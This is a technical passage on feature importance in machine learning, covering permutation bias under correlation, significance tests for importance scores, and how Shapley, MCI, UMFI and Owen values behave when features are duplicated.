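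A larger simulation used ten features and 2,000 rows, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂. Random forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above three other features with the same true coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. Linear models kept the correct order. But x₁ and x₂ both affect the target, so this simulation shows inflated scores for relevant features, not credit for an irrelevant one.

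More data reduces the problem. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes tests of many kinds of model on 1,000 rows with a conditionally null feature. The feature's permutation importance was close to zero for all but support vector regression and nearest-neighbour models, which relied on it slightly at very high correlations.

Hooker and Mentch recommend either retraining the model after dropping or shuffling the feature, or replacing each of its values with one that is plausible given the rest of the row. Both options take more computation and change what is measured. Like ablation, they measure only what a feature adds to all the others.

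### Restricted permutations

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a way to generate plausible replacement values:

1. Convert each column to a normal distribution, keeping the order of its values.
2. Predict the converted feature from the other features, and record the prediction error for each row.
3. Shuffle these errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
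4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

The new values always stay within the feature's observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones if the converted columns are jointly normal.

One test of this used Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature function, with 2,000 rows and 50 repetitions. Raising the correlation between x₁ and x₂ from 0 to 0.9 lowers the correct score of each from 0.167 to 0.033, because each then adds little information beyond the other. With restricted permutations, the scores from linear models and neural networks nearly matched the correct values, while those from random forests varied more. With unrestricted permutations, the scores of x₁ and x₂ stayed near 0.167 for the linear models and neural networks, and rose for the random forests.

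The effect can be very large on real data. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston housing dataset, which has 506 rows and 13 features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the mean squared error by about 220, while predicting the average house value for every row would give a total error of 84. With restricted permutations, the increase was 0.72. A second version of their method, which generates the new values differently, gave an increase of 54. The two versions should agree if the converted columns are jointly normal, so the gap suggests that this assumption fails here, and the correct score is unknown.

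Shapley values have the same problem if the method fills in missing features with values from unrelated rows. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, the property tax rate had a SHAP score of 448 in the regression, and one of the predictions behind this score was −1000. The random forest was much less affected, since a tree's prediction is an average of target values in the training data.

### Testing whether a score is more than chance

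An irrelevant feature rarely scores exactly zero in a finite sample, even if the score is unbiased. To judge whether a score like 0.02 means anything, we need to know what scores an irrelevant feature would get.

One way to test whether a feature's score is higher than chance would produce is to shuffle the target, retrain the model and compute the scores again. The shuffled target has no connection with any feature, so repeating this gives a null distribution, the range of scores that arise by chance. If the real score is higher than all 99 scores from 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. The comparison accounts for any bias from the number of possible splits, because the features haven't changed.

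Training a new model for each shuffle is slow for data with thousands of genes. Nembrini and colleagues use a faster method that needs only one forest. If a score is symmetric around zero for irrelevant features, negative scores must be due to chance. They combine all the negative scores, the same scores with their signs flipped, and any zeros to form the null distribution. This works only if the dataset contains many irrelevant features.

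Shuffling the target tests whether the features are connected with it at all. It doesn't test whether x₂ adds anything beyond x₁, because shuffling also destroys the effect of x₁. Raskutti and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't compare methods unless they test the same kind of null hypothesis.

Knockoffs address the conditional question. A knockoff is an artificial feature that has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but carries no information about the target beyond what the real features contain. The model trains on the originals and knockoffs together. A conditionally null feature is equally likely to score higher or lower than its knockoff, so the number of knockoffs that score higher than their originals indicates how many high scores are due to chance. A researcher can use this number to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the selected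 features. The guarantee depends on constructing the knockoffs correctly, and Borgonovo and colleagues say that the necessary conditions fail in most realistic cases.

A related test handles one feature at a time. It draws, for example, 19 replacement columns from the feature's distribution given the other features, then computes an importance score for the real column and each replacement. If the feature is conditionally null, all 20 columns are equivalent, so the real one has a 5% chance of getting the highest score. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) extends this idea to data that arrive over time. It also points out that such tests actually check whether the real and replacement scores are interchangeable, which can be true even for a relevant feature, for instance if the model hasn't learned to use it.

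### Why zero is the hardest value to test

Checking whether the usual confidence interval, based on the score's estimated standard error, contains zero works badly when the true score is exactly zero, because many importance scores behave like squares.

In Hooker and Mentch's formula, a linear model's permutation importance is proportional to the square of its fitted coefficient b. Suppose b has a standard error of 0.1. If the true coefficient is 1, b² is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the true coefficient is 0, b² is far from normal, and because it can't be negative, it averages 0.01 instead of 0. The usual approximation for the standard error of b², 2|b| × 0.1, shrinks to zero as b does.

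The resulting 95% interval, b² ± 1.96 × 0.2|b|, excludes zero only when |b| exceeds 0.392, almost four standard errors. For an irrelevant feature, this happens about once in 11,000 samples instead of once in 20. The test therefore misses an estimated coefficient of 0.3, which an ordinary test of b would easily detect. In a linear model we can test b directly, but a random forest has no such coefficient.

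The errors can also go the other way. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) cites work showing that a t-test on permutation importance gives too many false positives when features are highly correlated, and says that no fully valid test for permutation importance is known. *Inference under First-Order Degeneracy* (2026) shows that the difficulty is general. It rules out standard confidence intervals near points where the leading term of the estimate vanishes, as it does for b² at zero. It also shows that, under fairly broad conditions, a test with the same false-positive rate throughout the null hypothesis must have low power near those points.

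Comparing the errors of two models, one with the feature and one without it, has the same problem. If the feature is irrelevant, the two models make nearly the same errors on the same rows, and the leading random terms cancel. *Model-Agnostic and Uncertainty-Aware Dimensionality Reduction in Supervised Learning* (2026) addresses this in a related task, choosing how many dimensions to keep, by evaluating the two models on partly different rows. The difference in errors then has ordinary random variation, so a standard test can be used. More overlap between the rows usually gives the test more power, but nearly complete overlap can increase false positives again.

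Gradient boosting builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors. *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (2025) derives a chi-squared test of whether such a model needs a given set of features. The test uses held-out points and a statistic that is jointly normal when the features are unnecessary.

A sign test doesn't need the normal approximation. For each held-out row, we replace the feature's value with a draw from its distribution given the other features, and record whether the model's error rises or falls. If the feature is conditionally null and the replacement distribution is correct, a rise and a fall are equally likely in the rows where the error changes. We can therefore compare the number of rises among those rows to a binomial distribution with probability 1/2.

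Burk (2026) offers this test and three others in the R package *xplainfi*, and recommends a permutation test on the differences in error. According to the package's manual, these tests are guaranteed to be valid only with a single split into training and test data. Cross-validation trains several models on overlapping rows, so their results are not independent and the tests' stated error rates may be wrong.

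## What should happen to the scores when a feature is duplicated

Suppose merging two tables of house sales leaves floor area in the data twice. The second column is a clone of the first and adds no information, so v(S) is the same whether S contains one area column or both. Before the merge, the Shapley values were 0.4 for area and 0.2 for rooms. Afterwards, each area column scores 0.217 and rooms scores 0.167. The area columns now total 0.433, slightly more than area scored before, and the score for rooms has fallen by a sixth although nothing about rooms has changed.

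Whether this is a fault depends on what should have happened instead. At least five different requirements pass for "clone invariance":

- **Equal credit:** the original and its clone get the same score.
- **No increase:** the original's score does not rise.
- **Constant total:** the original and its clones together get what the original got before.
- **Others unchanged:** every other feature keeps its score.
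- **Duplication invariance:** no existing score changes, whether the original's or another feature's.

In the house example, the Shapley value meets the first two and breaks the other three.

Authors want different properties from this list. Pries and colleagues prove that their method has the no-increase property. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes a market that pays sellers for features that improve a buyer's predictions. Its "robustness to replication" means that the copies' total must not rise. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, call this weak robustness and call a market strictly robust if the seller's total stays exactly the same. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, ask for duplication invariance.

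Some of these requirements imply others. Duplication invariance implies both "no increase" and "others unchanged". If a method is efficient and the other features keep their scores, the copies' total must also stay constant, because the overall sum has not changed. But some requirements conflict. If the copies get equal credit, a constant total gives each copy half of the original score, while duplication invariance gives each copy all of it.

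All of this assumes that v depends only on the information in S, but a trained model can violate that assumption. Ridge regression penalises a weight less when the weight is split between two copies of a feature, and a nearest-neighbour model counts a duplicated feature twice in its distances. The measured v can therefore shift a little when a feature is duplicated, even before any rule divides the credit.

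### Three requirements that cannot all hold

No method has efficiency, equal credit and duplication invariance together. The proof needs only one dataset:

1. Let Y = X, with v({X}) = 1. By efficiency, X scores 1.
2. Add a clone of X. The total is still 1, so by efficiency and equal credit each column scores ½.
3. Duplication invariance says that X still scores 1, which contradicts step 2.

Any two of efficiency, equal credit and duplication invariance are compatible. The Shapley value satisfies efficiency and equal credit, and the feature-alone rule satisfies equal credit and duplication invariance. The rule that credits each feature with what it adds in column order satisfies efficiency and duplication invariance, as long as new columns always go at the end, where a clone adds nothing and scores zero. This last combination is unattractive because the scores of two identical columns then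 depend on which came first, whereas a method with order invariance must give them equal credit. Rules designed to satisfy duplication invariance therefore usually don't satisfy efficiency.

### Three rules on two small datasets

The table shows the scores before and after cloning for the dataset Y = X and for the XOR of two fair coin tosses, where the clone is a copy of X₁.

| Rule | Y = X, before | Y = X, after (X, clone) | XOR, before (X₁, X₂) | XOR, after (X₁, clone, X₂) |
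|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ablation | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |

The Shapley values for XOR come from counting the orders in which each feature completes the pair. X₂ completes it whenever X₁ or its clone comes before X₂, which happens in four of the six orders. X₁ completes it only in the order X₂, X₁, clone. X₁ and X₂ had equal scores before the duplication, but X₁ now scores a quarter as much as X₂.

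Someone who reads ablation's two zeros for Y = X as permission to delete both columns loses the whole signal. With near-copies, the ablation scores shrink towards zero gradually. For a linear model, *Feature Importance* (2023) writes the ablation score of feature 1 as

β₁² × (mean squared error when predicting X₁ from the other features),

where β₁ is its coefficient. With two standardised features that have a correlation of ρ, the second factor is 1 − ρ² if the best prediction of one from the other is linear. It is 0.19 at a correlation of 0.9, about 0.02 at 0.99, and zero for a clone.

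Here is how the three rules fare in general, for a v that never falls as features are added:

| Requirement | Feature alone | Ablation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | yes | yes | yes |
| No increase | yes | yes | yes |
| Constant total | no | no | no |
| Others unchanged | yes | yes | no |
| Duplication invariance | yes | no | no |

Under ablation, duplicating X doesn't change the other features' scores, because removing one of them causes the same loss whether the data contain one copy of X or two. Of the three rules, only the Shapley value changes the other features' scores when X is duplicated.

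### Why a clone cannot raise the original's Shapley value

Pries and colleagues prove this for their dependency measure, and the proof works for any v that never decreases when a feature is added. We start with n features and add a clone of X.

1. X adds nothing to a set that already contains the clone, so only the sets S without the clone matter. These are the same sets as before, and X adds the same amount to each.
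2. The weight of each set changes from |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! to |S|! (n − |S|)! / (n + 1)!. The ratio of the new weight to the old one is (n − |S|)/(n + 1), which is always less than 1.
3. Since v never falls, every contribution is zero or positive, so no term in the sum grows. The score falls, unless X is null and scores zero both times.

*What makes you unique?* (Seiler, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives a simple argument for the ratio. In any order of the original n features, where S is the set of features before X, a new column can be inserted in n + 1 places. If it goes into one of the |S| + 1 places before X and makes X redundant, X adds nothing. If it goes into one of the n − |S| places after X, X's contribution is unchanged.

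They apply this to a more extreme case than a clone, in which the table gains a key, such as a customer number, that identifies every row. Their method scores features by how well they single out one person in a dataset, so the key makes all the other features redundant at once. The ratio (n − |S|)/(n + 1) averages ½ over the possible sizes of S, so the key should roughly halve every other feature's score. Features that contribute mostly on their own lose less than half, and features that contribute mostly in combination lose more.

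The third step fails if adding a feature can lower v. In the earlier XOR example, with the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), v is 1 for either feature alone and 0 for the two together, and both Shapley values are zero. Suppose we add a clone of the first feature, and knowing the clone is as good as knowing the original. Of the six possible orders, the original adds 1 in the two where it comes first and −1 in the one where it comes after the second feature and before the clone. It adds 0 in the other three, so its score rises from 0 to 1/6.

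### The copies' total can rise or fall

There are two copies, so their total gives each set S a weight of 2(n − |S|)/(n + 1) times the old one. This factor is above 1 for small sets and below 1 for large ones. Let z(s) be the average amount that X adds to a set of s other features. Then cloning X once changes the total by

(1/n) Σₛ [ (n − 1 − 2s) / (n + 1) ] × z(s),

where s runs from 0 to n − 1. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, derive an equivalent formula. The factors in square brackets are symmetric around zero. With five features, for example, they are 2/3, 1/3, 0, −1/3 and −2/3. The total therefore rises if X contributes more to small sets than to large ones, and falls in the opposite case.

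Pries and colleagues have a dataset where it rises. Let Y = X₁ + 2X₂ + 4X₃, where the three features are independent fair bits, so that Y takes each value from 0 to 7 with probability 1/8. Take the Berkelmans-Pries dependency as v:

- Learning one bit leaves four possible values at probability ¼ each. All eight probabilities move by 1/8, a total shift of 1. The largest possible shift is 7/4, so one bit has a dependency of 4/7.
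- Learning two bits leaves two possible values at probability ½ each. The total shift is 3/2, and the dependency is 6/7.
- Learning all three bits gives a dependency of 1.

The first bit to arrive adds 4/7, the second 2/7 and the third 1/7, whichever bits they are, so by symmetry each scores 1/3. After X₁ is cloned, the copies' combined score weights these amounts by 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 instead of 1/3 each. That gives 2/7 + 2/21 + 1/42 = 17/42, or about 0.405, up from 0.333. X₂ and X₃ each fall from 0.333 to 0.298.

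For XOR, X₁ adds 0 on its own and 1 after X₂. When X₁ is duplicated, its score of 0.5 falls to a combined 0.333 for X₁ and its clone, and X₂ gains the difference.

Economists would call the three bits substitutes, because each is worth less when others are already there. They would call the two tosses complements, because each is worth more when the other is there, like a left shoe and a right shoe. Copying a feature makes it more likely that one of the copies comes early in the order. This raises the copies' total if the feature is a substitute, which is worth most early, and lowers it if the feature is a complement, which is worth least early.

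Han and colleagues prove that the total never falls when all the features are substitutes, meaning that a feature's contribution to a set never grows as the set grows. Their proof pairs each set that gains weight with a larger set that contains it and loses the same amount. Reversing the inequality shows that the total never rises when contributions never shrink as the set grows. If X adds the same amount to every set, the total stays constant and the other features keep their scores. The Shapley value will therefore pass a test for a constant total that uses only data of this kind, even though it does not keep the total constant in general.

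Adding more copies moves their total score further in the same direction. With very many copies, one of them almost always comes before all the other features, so the total approaches v({X}), the score under the feature-alone rule. This limit is 4/7, or 0.571, for X₁ in the three-bit example, and 0 for X₁ in XOR.

The Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value, averages a feature's marginal contributions over all sets of the other features, weighting each set equally. Han and colleagues show that adding one clone leaves the copies' total score equal to the original feature's score. With k extra copies, the total is (k + 1)/2ᵏ times the original score, so it falls to three quarters with two extra copies and one half with three. The drawback is that the Banzhaf value is not efficient.

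### A ranking that flips

Even when the total hardly moves, a ranking of single columns can turn over. Catav and colleagues give the example y = f₁ AND (f₂ OR f₃), where the three features are independent fair bits and v is the mutual information with y. The target can be 1 only if f₁ is 1, so f₁ is clearly the most important feature. It adds 0.55 bits on its own, 0.66 after one of the others and 0.75 after both, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.65. They report the scores for no copies and for three extra copies of f₁, and the same weights give the steps between:

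| Extra copies of f₁ | Each copy of f₁ | All copies of f₁ | f₂ and f₃, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.18 |

With the third extra copy, f₁ drops from first place to last. The total credit for its information has fallen by less than a tenth, but it is now split among four columns.

The same thing happened with real measurements. Catav and colleagues used 50 genes from 571 breast cancer patients and let v(S) measure how well a logistic regression on the genes in S predicts which of four subtypes a patient has. They estimated Shapley values from 32,768 random feature orders, duplicated the top-ranked gene three times and estimated them again. The gene that had been third replaced it at the top. The distance between the top-three lists before and after duplication, where 0 means no change, was 1.00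 for the Shapley value, 0.12 for ablation and 0 for the feature-alone rule.

### The case for sharing credit

The best argument for splitting applies when the scores divide a fixed amount. If a buyer pays $100 for better predictions and two sellers offer the same column, the sellers can't both have $100. They shouldn't both get nothing either, but they would if ablation scores set the payments. *A Marketplace for Data* gives this problem as its reason for preferring the Shapley value.

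Pries and colleagues make the same argument about information. They argue that if the features together contain no more information about the target than before, there is no more credit to distribute, and that information becomes less valuable once more than one feature contains it. *Feature Importance* quotes supporters of the Shapley value who make another version of the case. They say it deals with correlated features because it gives two collinear predictors the same positive score, where other measures give both zero. The paper agrees that the Shapley value distributes the signal among correlated features, but disputes that this solves the problem.

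The argument from a fixed budget is sound, but it supports keeping the copies' combined score equal to the original feature's score, which the Shapley value doesn't do. If the copies only split the original's score, each copy of X₁ in the three-bit example would score 0.167. Each scores 0.202 instead, and the scores of the two features that weren't duplicated fall to make up the difference.

When the scores are payments, sellers will duplicate features to earn more. In the market example, two sellers with identical features get half each. If one of them lists the feature a second time under a false name, the Shapley value gives that seller two thirds. Falconer and colleagues calculate that a seller with K extra copies gets (K + 1)/(K + 2) of the money, so a seller with nine gets 10/11. To discourage this, *A Marketplace for Data* reduces the score of any feature that resembles others on sale.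 Falconer and colleagues object that this leaves part of the revenue unpaid, punishes honest sellers whose data happen to be correlated, and still lets a seller accept a loss to hurt a rival. Their own market instead changes the value function so that a copy earns nothing if the fitted model gives it no weight.

### The case against sharing credit

Catav and colleagues object that dividing importance among related features can mislead scientists. Suppose f₁ indicates a protein in a blood sample. A researcher who suspects that the mechanism behind this protein causes a disease will naturally measure more proteins that the same mechanism triggers. Their levels will be highly correlated, and each will get a smaller Shapley value than the first protein would have had alone. Even if the researcher is right about the mechanism, each protein will appear less important as more of them are measured.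 This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the ranking to decide which experiment to run next, and such a scientist has no fixed total of importance to divide among the features.

Kumar and colleagues raise a related worry about fairness audits. Suppose a model uses a protected attribute, and another column that nobody regards as sensitive matches it perfectly. An auditor who includes both columns will report a different score for the attribute than one who merges them, even though the two versions of the model give identical predictions for every real person. By the proof above, if v never falls, adding perfect proxies can only make the protected attribute look less important. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and others to give all the credit to whichever copy comes first causally. This deliberately abandons equal credit. It also makes the scores depend on how much causal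 knowledge the user supplies, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

People who want to select features object instead that sharing gives redundant features too much credit. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃ and X₃ influences Y, with fresh noise of variance 1 at each step. Once X₃ is known, the other two add no information about Y. Yet the variance each feature adds, averaged over the six orders, is 1/3 for X₁, 5/6 for X₂ and 11/6 for X₃. Ablation correctly gives X₁ and X₂ zero. But if X₃ is duplicated, ablation gives all four columns zero, so anyone selecting features by ablation has to delete one column at a time and recompute the scores after each deletion.

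*Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) rejects the question. It argues that when several variables are perfectly correlated, the data cannot show how important any single one is, and an honest confidence interval for that importance would be infinitely long. A score of ½ for each copy comes from the symmetry axiom, not from the data. The paper also sees no reason why a measure of importance in a regression should involve all the smaller models that the Shapley value averages over. It is right that the data cannot show the importance of each column, but they can show that the information the copies share matters a great deal, and an infinite interval for each column hides that.

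*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* concludes that lowering the scores of correlated features may or may not be a distortion, depending on the purpose. Someone predicting house prices may want to lower the score for number of rooms because it overlaps with surface area, or may want to keep both scores high because both features are useful predictors.

### Merging copies before scoring

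For exact copies, four of the five requirements are compatible with efficiency. One method is to keep one copy of each feature, compute the Shapley values, and divide each feature's score equally among its copies. If v never decreases when a feature is added, this method satisfies every requirement except duplication invariance. In the house example, each area column gets 0.2 and rooms keeps its 0.2.

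The drawback is that the scores depend on whether two columns match exactly. Suppose Y = X and the data contain X, a clone of X, and a column with X's 0s and 1s swapped. All three carry the same information, so Shapley's symmetry axiom requires a score of 1/3 for each. Merging only the exact copies gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Treating any two columns that determine each other as copies fixes this case. But Seiler and colleagues point out that real duplicates are more likely to be pairs such as a customer's email address and mobile number, which correspond almost one to one. A single customer with two mobile numbers would then be enough to make the pair count as two features instead of one and change the scores of all the other features.

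## Importance scores designed to ignore duplication

Merging exact copies protects the scores of all the other features, but the duplicated feature still has to share its own score with its clone. Catav and colleagues want it to keep the whole score. Since efficiency, equal credit and duplication invariance can't all hold, they give up efficiency. Their score, Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI), is the most that a feature adds to any set of other features:

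MCI(i) = max over all S of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

In the house example, floor area adds 0.5 on its own and 0.3 after rooms, so its MCI is 0.5. Rooms adds 0.3 on its own and 0.1 after floor area, so its MCI is 0.3. In the XOR example, each toss adds 0 on its own and 1 after the other, so each scores 1. If we clone X₁, all three columns score 1.

### Three axioms and one rule

MCI follows from three axioms:

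- **Marginal contribution:** a feature's score is at least its ablation score.
- **Elimination:** deleting some features never raises the score of the features that remain.
- **Minimalism:** no rule that satisfies the first two axioms gives any feature a lower score.

The case for elimination is that a feature may be useful only in combination with others, as in XOR. Once it has been found useful in some combination, recording more columns doesn't change that.

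Catav and colleagues prove that MCI is the only rule with all three properties, provided that v never falls as features are added. The idea of the proof is short:

1. Let S be the set to which feature i adds the most, and delete every feature except i and the members of S.
2. In the reduced data, S contains all the other features. The marginal contribution axiom therefore requires i to score at least what it adds to S, which is MCI(i).
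3. Put the deleted features back. By elimination, this can't lower the score of i, so any rule that satisfies the first two axioms gives i at least MCI(i).
4. MCI satisfies both axioms itself. The ablation score is one of the contributions it compares, and deleting features only removes candidates from the comparison. It is therefore the smallest such rule.

Only the minimalism axiom forces a null feature's score to be zero. A rule that gives every feature the full value v(N) satisfies the first two axioms, even though it gives useless features as much credit as useful ones.

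Elimination also gives half of duplication invariance, because it means that adding a clone of X can't lower any existing score. Adding the clone can't raise one either. If another feature's best set contains the clone, we can replace the clone with X, or drop it if X is already there, without changing any value. The resulting set was already available before the cloning. X adds nothing to a set that contains its clone, so the clone doesn't give X a better set. The clone gets the same score as X because they are interchangeable.

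Features can also keep their MCI scores when they are correlated but not identical. Suppose Y = X₁, and every other feature is a noisy measurement of X₁ that explains a quarter of the variance of X₁. The MCI is 1 for X₁ and 0.25 for each noisy feature, however many there are. The Shapley value of X₁ falls from 1 when it is the only feature to 0.48 with nine noisy features and 0.11 with 99.

### What the experiments found

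Catav and colleagues compared MCI with the feature-alone rule, ablation, the Shapley value and SAGE. SAGE is a Shapley method that explains one trained model instead of training a new one for each set of features. One test used the target Y = 3A + 2B + C, where A, B and C are independent and the features are noisy copies of them. MCI, the Shapley value and SAGE all ranked the features correctly when there was one copy of each variable. With twelve copies of A, four of B and one of C, the Shapley value and SAGE ranked C first and the copies of A last.

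MCI's rank correlation with the true order was 0.68, and theirs was −0.68. The copies of A are tied in the true order, which limits the correlation of any ranking without ties to about 0.69, so MCI's order was essentially perfect and theirs reversed.

The feature-alone rule did as well as MCI on that test, but it failed when the target was the sign of f₁ × f₂ × f₃, which no single feature helps predict. This dataset had 100,000 rows and three other features that were irrelevant, and the values of v came from a small neural network. After the researchers added two more noisy copies of f₁, only MCI still gave the f₁ columns undiminished scores. MCI can also report the set of features to which a given feature adds the most. For every copy of f₁, this set was {f₂, f₃}, which reveals the interaction.

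Of the 50 breast cancer genes, ten were already known to be related to the disease. MCI and the feature-alone rule both filled the top three places with known genes, scoring 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the same three places, the Shapley value and SAGE each scored 0.77, and ablation scored 0.30. The feature-alone rule matched MCI at almost every list length, so these data provide little evidence about whether searching over sets helps.

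Next, they kept the ten known genes and five times drew the other 40 at random from genes only weakly correlated with the ten. The average distance between two rankings of the known genes, where 0 means identical, was 0.03 for MCI, 0.23 for the Shapley value, 0.28 for SAGE and 0.34 for ablation.

They also predicted deaths among 7,889 patients with bloodstream infections. Adding five blood measurements correlated with red blood cell count raised the rescaled MCI of red blood cell count by 32% and lowered its rescaled Shapley value by 46%. Nobody knows the correct score, so this only confirms that the two rules behave as their formulas suggest.

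In an earlier version of the paper, Catav and colleagues extended their duplication test, which copies the top feature three times, from the gene data to six public datasets. MCI's top three features never changed. With the Shapley value, the top feature fell to second or third place in the heart disease and wine quality data. Over all 11 wine features, however, MCI's ranking moved more than the Shapley value's (0.18 compared with 0.05). The theorem assumes exact values of v, but the values in this test came from a limited sample.

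### What the maximum costs

MCI scores add up to at least v(N), and often to much more. In XOR, the two tosses have a total value of 1, but their MCI scores add up to 2, and each clone raises that sum by 1. MCI scores are therefore not shares of a total and can't be used to divide a payment.

Computing MCI exactly requires a value for all 2ⁿ feature sets, but some special cases have shortcuts. If every feature adds less as the set grows, MCI equals the value of the feature alone. If only small combinations matter, a program can skip the large sets.

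Otherwise it can sample feature orders, as for the Shapley value, but the largest contribution found is only a lower bound on the MCI. Suppose one of 20 features contributes only when added to one particular set of nine others. A sample of 32,768 orders, the number used for the gene data, has less than a 2% chance of including that case. If the sample misses it, the estimated MCI is zero, while the estimated Shapley value barely changes.

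Catav and colleagues prove that the error in an MCI score is at most twice the largest error in any v(S), so it disappears with enough data. In a small sample, however, errors in v tend to inflate the score, because MCI takes the largest estimated contribution. For example, if a null feature is one of 11 features and its estimated contributions to the 1,024 possible sets have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, their average will be very close to zero but the largest will be about 0.03. Real errors are correlated, which makes the inflation smaller but doesn't reverse it.

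Janssen and colleagues observed this in the gene data. They shuffled the values of the 40 other genes among the patients to make them uninformative, and computed MCI using only sets of up to two genes. Even so, each score was the largest of 1,226 differences. Over 200 runs, each of the 40 shuffled genes had a median score above zero.

Finally, MCI gives credit to features unrelated to the target, and more data would not fix this problem. The marginal contribution axiom requires this credit whenever such a feature improves the full model, as earaches do when the data include gum chewing. In the suppressor example, where x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, x₂ raises v from ½ to 1, so its MCI is ½. Janssen and colleagues simulated a similar case with two unrelated features and two related ones, and MCI gave the unrelated pair more than half of the total importance.

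### Global scores that are not averages of local ones

In their first theorem, Harel and colleagues prove that the MCI axioms are incompatible with a natural two-part requirement on local scores. The global v(S) must be the average of the local v(S) over all rows, and each feature's global score must be the average of its local scores.

Their counterexample, with its arithmetic corrected, has two features and two equally likely rows:

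| | v(f₀) | v(f₁) | v(both) | MCI of f₀ | MCI of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two rows | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| MCI computed from the average v | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Feature f₀ adds the most in row 1 when it comes after f₁, and in row 2 when it comes first. Each local score can use the best set for its own row, but the global score must use one set for both rows. The Shapley value avoids this conflict because it uses the same weights for every row.

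This matters little to a scientist who only wants a global ranking of genes, but more to a hospital that wants to explain individual diagnoses and then summarise the explanations. The hospital could average the local MCI scores, which would still satisfy the marginal contribution and elimination axioms for the average v. This would mean giving up only minimalism, the hardest of the three axioms to defend on its own merits.

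### Removing the overlap first

Janssen and colleagues designed Ultra-Marginal Feature Importance (UMFI) to avoid both the exponential search and the credit for unrelated features. It scores feature i in two steps:

1. Transform the other features so that they are independent of i but, together with i, still contain all the information about the target that the original data did.
2. Measure v for the transformed features with and without i. The difference is the score.

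One way to do the first step is to predict every other feature from i by linear regression and keep only the prediction errors. A clone of i is predicted exactly, so its errors are all zero and it has no effect on the comparison. In the suppressor example, removing x₂ from x₁ leaves only the signal, which already predicts the target perfectly, so x₂ adds nothing and scores 0.

UMFI's redundancy axiom is stronger than duplication invariance. It requires every existing score to stay the same when any column computed from the existing ones is added, such as body mass index when height and weight are already there. If the new column and an old one determine each other, the two must also get equal scores.

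MCI violates this axiom. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin tosses and let Y = X₁, so that X₂ has an MCI of 0. Now add a column that is 1 when the tosses differ and 0 otherwise. This column is independent of Y, but together with X₂ it determines Y, so the MCI of X₂ rises from 0 to 1.

The same example shows that UMFI's definition can allow two different scores for the same feature. To score X₂, we can leave X₁ as it is, since it is already independent of X₂, and X₂ then scores 0. We can also replace X₁ with a column that shows whether the tosses differ. This column is also independent of X₂, and together with X₂ it contains all the information about Y, but X₂ now scores 1. Both choices meet the conditions in step 1.

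The main theorem avoids this ambiguity by specifying the method of removal. UMFI satisfies the elimination and redundancy axioms if the data are jointly normal, v increases linearly with mutual information, and linear regression removes the dependence. If faithfulness also holds, UMFI satisfies the blood relation axiom too. Janssen and colleagues add that the redundancy axiom holds for any distribution, but their proof selects the same transformed features before and after adding the redundant column, so software that selects different ones could violate the axiom.

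UMFI was compared with MCI in simulations with four features, 1,000 rows and 100 repetitions, using random forests to estimate v. In the simulation where MCI gave most of the importance to the two unrelated features, UMFI gave them almost none. Another target included an interaction between two correlated features, which MCI did not detect. Adding one of these features to the set reveals the interaction but also makes part of the other redundant, so MCI's maximum often comes from a different set. UMFI gave both features extra credit because it first removes the information they share.

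On the gene data, UMFI with linear regression gave 39 of the 40 shuffled genes a median score of zero. A version using optimal transport, which adjusts each feature's whole distribution, gave 31 of them a median of zero. Each UMFI score is a single difference rather than the maximum of several, so it doesn't systematically pick out errors that happen to raise the score.

UMFI is also much faster than MCI because it needs only two models per feature. In one hour on the same computer, UMFI could handle 3,000 to 4,000 features, while MCI could handle 19, or 130 if restricted to sets of at most two features. But UMFI's scores varied much more between runs, with a typical spread of 42% of the median using linear regression and 29% using optimal transport, compared with 7% for MCI. The removal step also failed on a river dataset with more overlap between features, where neither technique made the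 other features independent of the one being scored.

### Scoring groups of columns

Another solution is to score groups of columns instead of single ones. If X and its copies form a group, adding another copy to it doesn't change the group's value. The Shapley values of the groups therefore don't change either, and they still add up to the total. The earlier impossibility proof doesn't apply because it concerns the scores of single columns.

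The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, also divides each group's score among its members. It averages a feature's marginal contributions over only those orders in which the members of every group appear consecutively. For XOR with X₁ and its clone in one group and X₂ in another, four orders qualify. X₂ supplies the second input that XOR needs in two of them, and X₁ and the clone each supply it in one, so the scores are ½ for X₂ and ¼ for each copy. The ordinary Shapley value of X₂ is 2/3.

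Grouping exact copies gives the same scores as merging them and dividing the merged feature's score among them. Grouping is more useful for near-copies, such as email addresses and mobile numbers, because a user can group them even if a few rows don't match. It suits someone who has to divide a fixed sum, or who thinks in larger units, such as a biologist comparing whole pathways.

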